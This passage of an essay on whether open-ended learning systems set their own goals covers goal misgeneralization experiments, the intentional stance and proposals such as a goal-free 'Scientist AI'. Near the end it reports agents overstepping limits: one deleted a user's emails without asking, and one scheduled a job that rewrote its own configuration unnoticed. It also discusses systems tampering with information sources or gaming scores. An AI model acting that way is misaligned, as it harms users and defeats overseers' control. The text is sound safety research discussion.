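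Likewise, Alice and Bob together form a system that sets itself goals and learns to reach them, although Bob alone only follows orders. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) uses a narrower definition for language, excluding agents that only follow instructions, because they don't set their own goals. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) adds a category for *teachable* agents, which generate goals but let people influence them through instructions, demonstrations or feedback. SIMA 2 and its task-setter fit this description if they count as one agent, since people steer the tasks through the task-setter's prompt.

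### The generator as an examiner

The opposing view is that a generator with a fixed score chooses problems without setting goals, just as an examiner writes the questions for an exam whose purpose somebody else decides. PAIRED's adversary, for example, designs mazes, but it always earns its reward from those that one agent can solve and another can't.

On this view, Alice doesn't really set goals either, because its goals are a means to a higher score. In OpenAI's experiments, Alice scored higher when Bob failed, so building a tower brought the highest score while Bob couldn't copy it. If the researchers had rewarded Alice for goals that Bob reached easily, the towers would probably have disappeared.

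If this argument rests only on goals being means, it would also rule out many human goals. A person who studies for an exam in order to get a job still has the goal of passing. Colas and colleagues also note that the human habit of acquiring skills came from evolution, which selected for reproductive success and not for any particular skill. If an outside criterion disqualified a goal, people wouldn't have goals of their own.

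A better criterion is whether the system keeps pursuing the goal when the score stops rewarding it. For example, evolution favoured sexual desire because it led to reproduction, but people still pursue sex while using birth control. Alice's network keeps adjusting to its score, so it would presumably switch to whatever goals earned points next.

### Goals as the best prediction

A third view, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the *intentional stance*, attributes beliefs and desires to a system when doing so is a good way to predict it, without asking what is going on inside. *Agents and Devices* (2018) takes up three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so Newton's laws are the better description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it's cold" and "keep the room near this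 temperature" are about equally simple. For the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo, a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

An observer can turn this into a calculation. Suppose a program moves around a grid and has four possible moves at each step. One hypothesis is that the program is an agent heading for a certain square. It would then move towards the square 80 percent of the time and choose equally among the other three moves the rest of the time. The other hypothesis is that it moves at random. The observer starts out thinking both equally likely, then watches five moves. If all five go towards the square, the probability of the agent hypothesis rises to 99.7 percent. If only three do, it rises to 70 percent.

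Under the intentional stance, PAIRED's adversary has a goal, because "it looks for mazes with high regret" predicts its behaviour better than any short mechanical rule. That goal is high regret, and the mazes are a means to it. The researchers wrote that objective, so attributing it to the adversary does not show that the adversary sets objectives.

The method has practical and philosophical limits. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that the calculation in *Agents and Devices* had been tried only in small grid worlds. Several goals may also fit the same behaviour, so the mathematics in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) looks for all of them. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that accepting this account means giving up on measuring goal-directedness objectively. That matters less for safety than it may seem, because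 an operator mainly needs to know what a system will do next.

### How the mix of problems shapes the learner's goal

All three views concern the generator, but the learner also ends up pursuing a goal, which may not be the one the reward was meant to encourage. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that earns a point for finding cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so going to the corner, which the paper calls a *proxy goal*, works almost as well as going to the cheese. The mouse can learn the difference only from mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

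Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 training mazes are of this kind, and that scores run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner might fail those 5 and solve the other 995, for an average 0.005 below perfect. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could therefore end with this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that pursues the proxy can score well enough to be accepted if the share of revealing levels is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training.

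But the mouse's regret on each of the 5 revealing mazes is 1, so a generator that maximizes regret would keep choosing them until the mouse went for the cheese. The researchers prove that if a policy can see the whole level and its worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the smallest possible, it loses at most 0.01 on any mix of levels from the same problem space.

The researchers varied the share of revealing levels from none to all, then tested the agents only on revealing levels. With random training levels, the mouse learned the wrong goal unless about 10 percent of the mazes had the cheese away from the corner. With robust replay or ACCEL, 1 percent was enough. Agents trained using ACCEL with an exact regret calculation learned the right goal in all three test games at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

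ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than training on random levels in one game, where a mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key usually worked well. The levels that could expose the flaw in this habit had 10 keys and 3 chests. Like Maximum Monte Carlo, the estimate relied on the mouse's best past score. That score was rarely high on levels with few chests, so the estimate understated how much better the mouse could do on them.

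If the random generator never moves the cheese, replay can't help, and ACCEL succeeds only if its edits can move the cheese. The reward must also be correct in levels where the cheese is outside the corner. If a person forgot to reward the mouse for reaching the cheese in those levels, it would learn to run to the corner under any curriculum.

The researchers in these experiments rewarded only cheese, but the mix of levels led the learner to pursue the wrong goal, the corner. Changing the mix corrected this, whether a person raised the share of revealing mazes or a program searched for them. A generator that chooses only levels can therefore help determine the goals that the learner pursues outside training, the last item in the table, even if the generator doesn't represent any goals itself.

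The order of training matters as well. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on a single object, and the others trained on one and then another. The researchers then put each agent in new mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. Training had not taught the agents how to choose between objects, yet their choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object correctly predicted which one was more popular in about 90 percent of held-out pairs.

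Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even when the two goals had nothing in common. When the goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about what was new. An agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring would therefore tend to care about red and pay less attention to rings. Swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences significantly.

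Brown and Young chose these sequences themselves, and two stages in a small maze are far simpler than a curriculum that changes thousands of times. Their results still give a reason to save the levels of an automatic curriculum and their order, because a researcher may need both to explain what an agent came to prefer.

### Creativity and control

This gap between what people reward and what a learner pursues is central to the debate about the safety of open-ended systems. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish the *ideal objective*, which is what the designers want, from the *explicit incentives*, which are what the algorithm rewards, and the *agent incentives*, which are what the resulting agents pursue. In evolution, the explicit incentive was survival and reproduction, and the agent incentives include hunger. Hunger once helped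 people survive, but where food is plentiful it contributes to obesity.

Ordinary machine learning usually turns the ideal objective directly into a score. In open-ended search, the incentives are often only a guess about what will lead to something useful. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules without specifying the products. They think this indirect control may make safety harder. Past attempts to steer living systems give some reason for caution. Cane toads released in Australia did great damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve, although breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations.

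Ecoffet and colleagues also argue that an agent that went beyond its explicit incentives might be desirable, a view few safety researchers would welcome. They reason that much of what people value, such as art and justice, exists because humans stopped devoting themselves to reproduction. But they acknowledge that a very capable system could also pursue a worthless end, and that departing from its incentives would not necessarily lead to good results. Whether it does may depend on unsettled questions, such as whether there are moral truths that any sufficiently rational agent would discover.

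Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that the danger follows from Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. If a system keeps producing results that are harder to predict, a safety check on today's results gives little assurance about later ones. They also argue that speed, novelty and safety trade off against one another, and they recommend limiting how much each result may differ from the last so that human reviewers can keep up.

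Sheth and colleagues' argument establishes less than it seems to, because unpredictable results aren't necessarily harmful. A program that produced endlessly surprising mazes would meet the definition without endangering anyone. The harm comes from what the system can do with its results. They also argue that behaviour is easier to predict in ordinary reinforcement learning than in open-ended systems, because the reward is fixed. But most generators of training problems have a fixed reward, and the mouse example shows that a fixed reward doesn't determine what an agent will pursue.

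The examples come mainly from OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own accounts. In one case, the agent lost an instruction to ask before acting when its working memory filled up, and it began deleting a user's emails. A person had assigned the task, so this is evidence about long-running agents rather than about agents setting goals. In a second case, which is closer to goal-setting, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

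Generated problems may also help with safety, because regret-based generators can find the rare situations that expose a wrong goal, as they did for the mouse. Sheth and colleagues agree that open-ended methods can find weaknesses in AI systems, but argue that these methods can also produce failures that are harder to foresee. Hughes and colleagues expect goal misgeneralization to be a risk for open-ended agents too, especially once they act outside narrow simulations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that training could make matters worse if it makes an agent more capable without correcting its goal, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

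### Proposing experiments without acting on them

One response is to build systems that choose problems but don't pursue ends in the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness, which they define as preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. Their proposed *Scientist AI* would be intelligent but have no goals and a greatly restricted ability to act. It would estimate how likely various theories are, given the data, and use those estimates to answer questions.

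It could also propose experiments, favouring those with a high *information gain*, meaning that the result is likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and one gives a 90 percent probability that a liquid will change colour while the other gives 10 percent. The experiment is expected to yield about 0.53 bits of information, out of a possible 1 bit. An experiment for which both theories predict the same result yields nothing. To avoid working through every combination of theory and result, Bengio and colleagues would train one network on simulated results to estimate the gain and another to propose experiments. A separate check would block dangerous experiments, and people would carry out the rest.

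Like the examiner, this proposer has a fixed score and chooses only the questions, which in its case are experiments. By the researchers' own definition, though, it isn't entirely free of goals, because it prefers informative experiments to uninformative ones. They also warn that such a system might tamper with the source of its information. To prevent this, they propose excluding tampering from the permitted experiments and having the system reason as if its own computations had no effect on the world. Having people run the experiments is probably the stronger safeguard, but it weakens if they approve proposals without understanding them.

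Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the part of the design that makes predictions in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The predictor's training must be *consequence-invariant*, meaning it depends on fixed data and prior assumptions, and never on what happens after someone uses a prediction. PAIRED's adversary would fail this condition because its reward depends on how two agents perform in its mazes. Under this and other assumptions, Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors that nothing in training encourages.

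The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse by people, or an agent that someone builds around the predictor. A program that used the predictor to choose experiments and then ran them would be such an agent. No one has shown that this design can match ordinary agents at research. If discovery depends on trying things and reacting to the results, as Hughes and colleagues suggest, the human who runs each experiment may become the bottleneck.

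### Tests for a particular system

The easiest test is to compare the problems a generator produces. If only the layouts and starting positions differ, the generator is choosing levels. If the reward rule also differs, the next step is to find out whether a program or a person wrote that rule.

To find out whether a generator's goals are only means, researchers could replace its score halfway through a run. For example, they could start rewarding Alice for goals that Bob reaches. If Alice soon switches to easy goals, the hard ones were a means to the old score. If it keeps building towers, it may just be slow to unlearn its old behavior, so the researchers should also train a new Alice on the new score and compare the two after the same amount of training on that score.

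To test what the learner pursues, researchers need situations in which the intended goal and the likely proxies lead to different behaviour. They would train several agents with the same reward but different mixes or orders of levels, then observe them in these situations without further training. If agents from one curriculum go for the cheese and agents from another go for the corner, the curriculum has shaped their goals. The average score alone could miss this, because an agent can score badly either by being incompetent or by competently doing something else.

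The intentional stance suggests a similar experiment, in which two observers write down in advance what they expect the system to do in an unfamiliar setting. One assumes that the system has a certain aim, and the other uses a simple mechanical rule. The setting should be unfamiliar because an assumed aim may predict the system's behavior well in the training environment but poorly elsewhere.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest copying an open-ended run partway through and continuing each copy with different random numbers. If the agents from the copies end up with different preferences, chance partly determined those preferences, and the designers can't predict an agent's goals from their specification alone.

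Researchers could test a system that proposes experiments by including a simulated instrument whose readings are easy to fake. Faked readings would earn a high information score but reveal nothing about the theories. If the system repeatedly chose them, it would be pursuing the score at the expense of knowledge, and the researchers would learn this before giving it a real laboratory.
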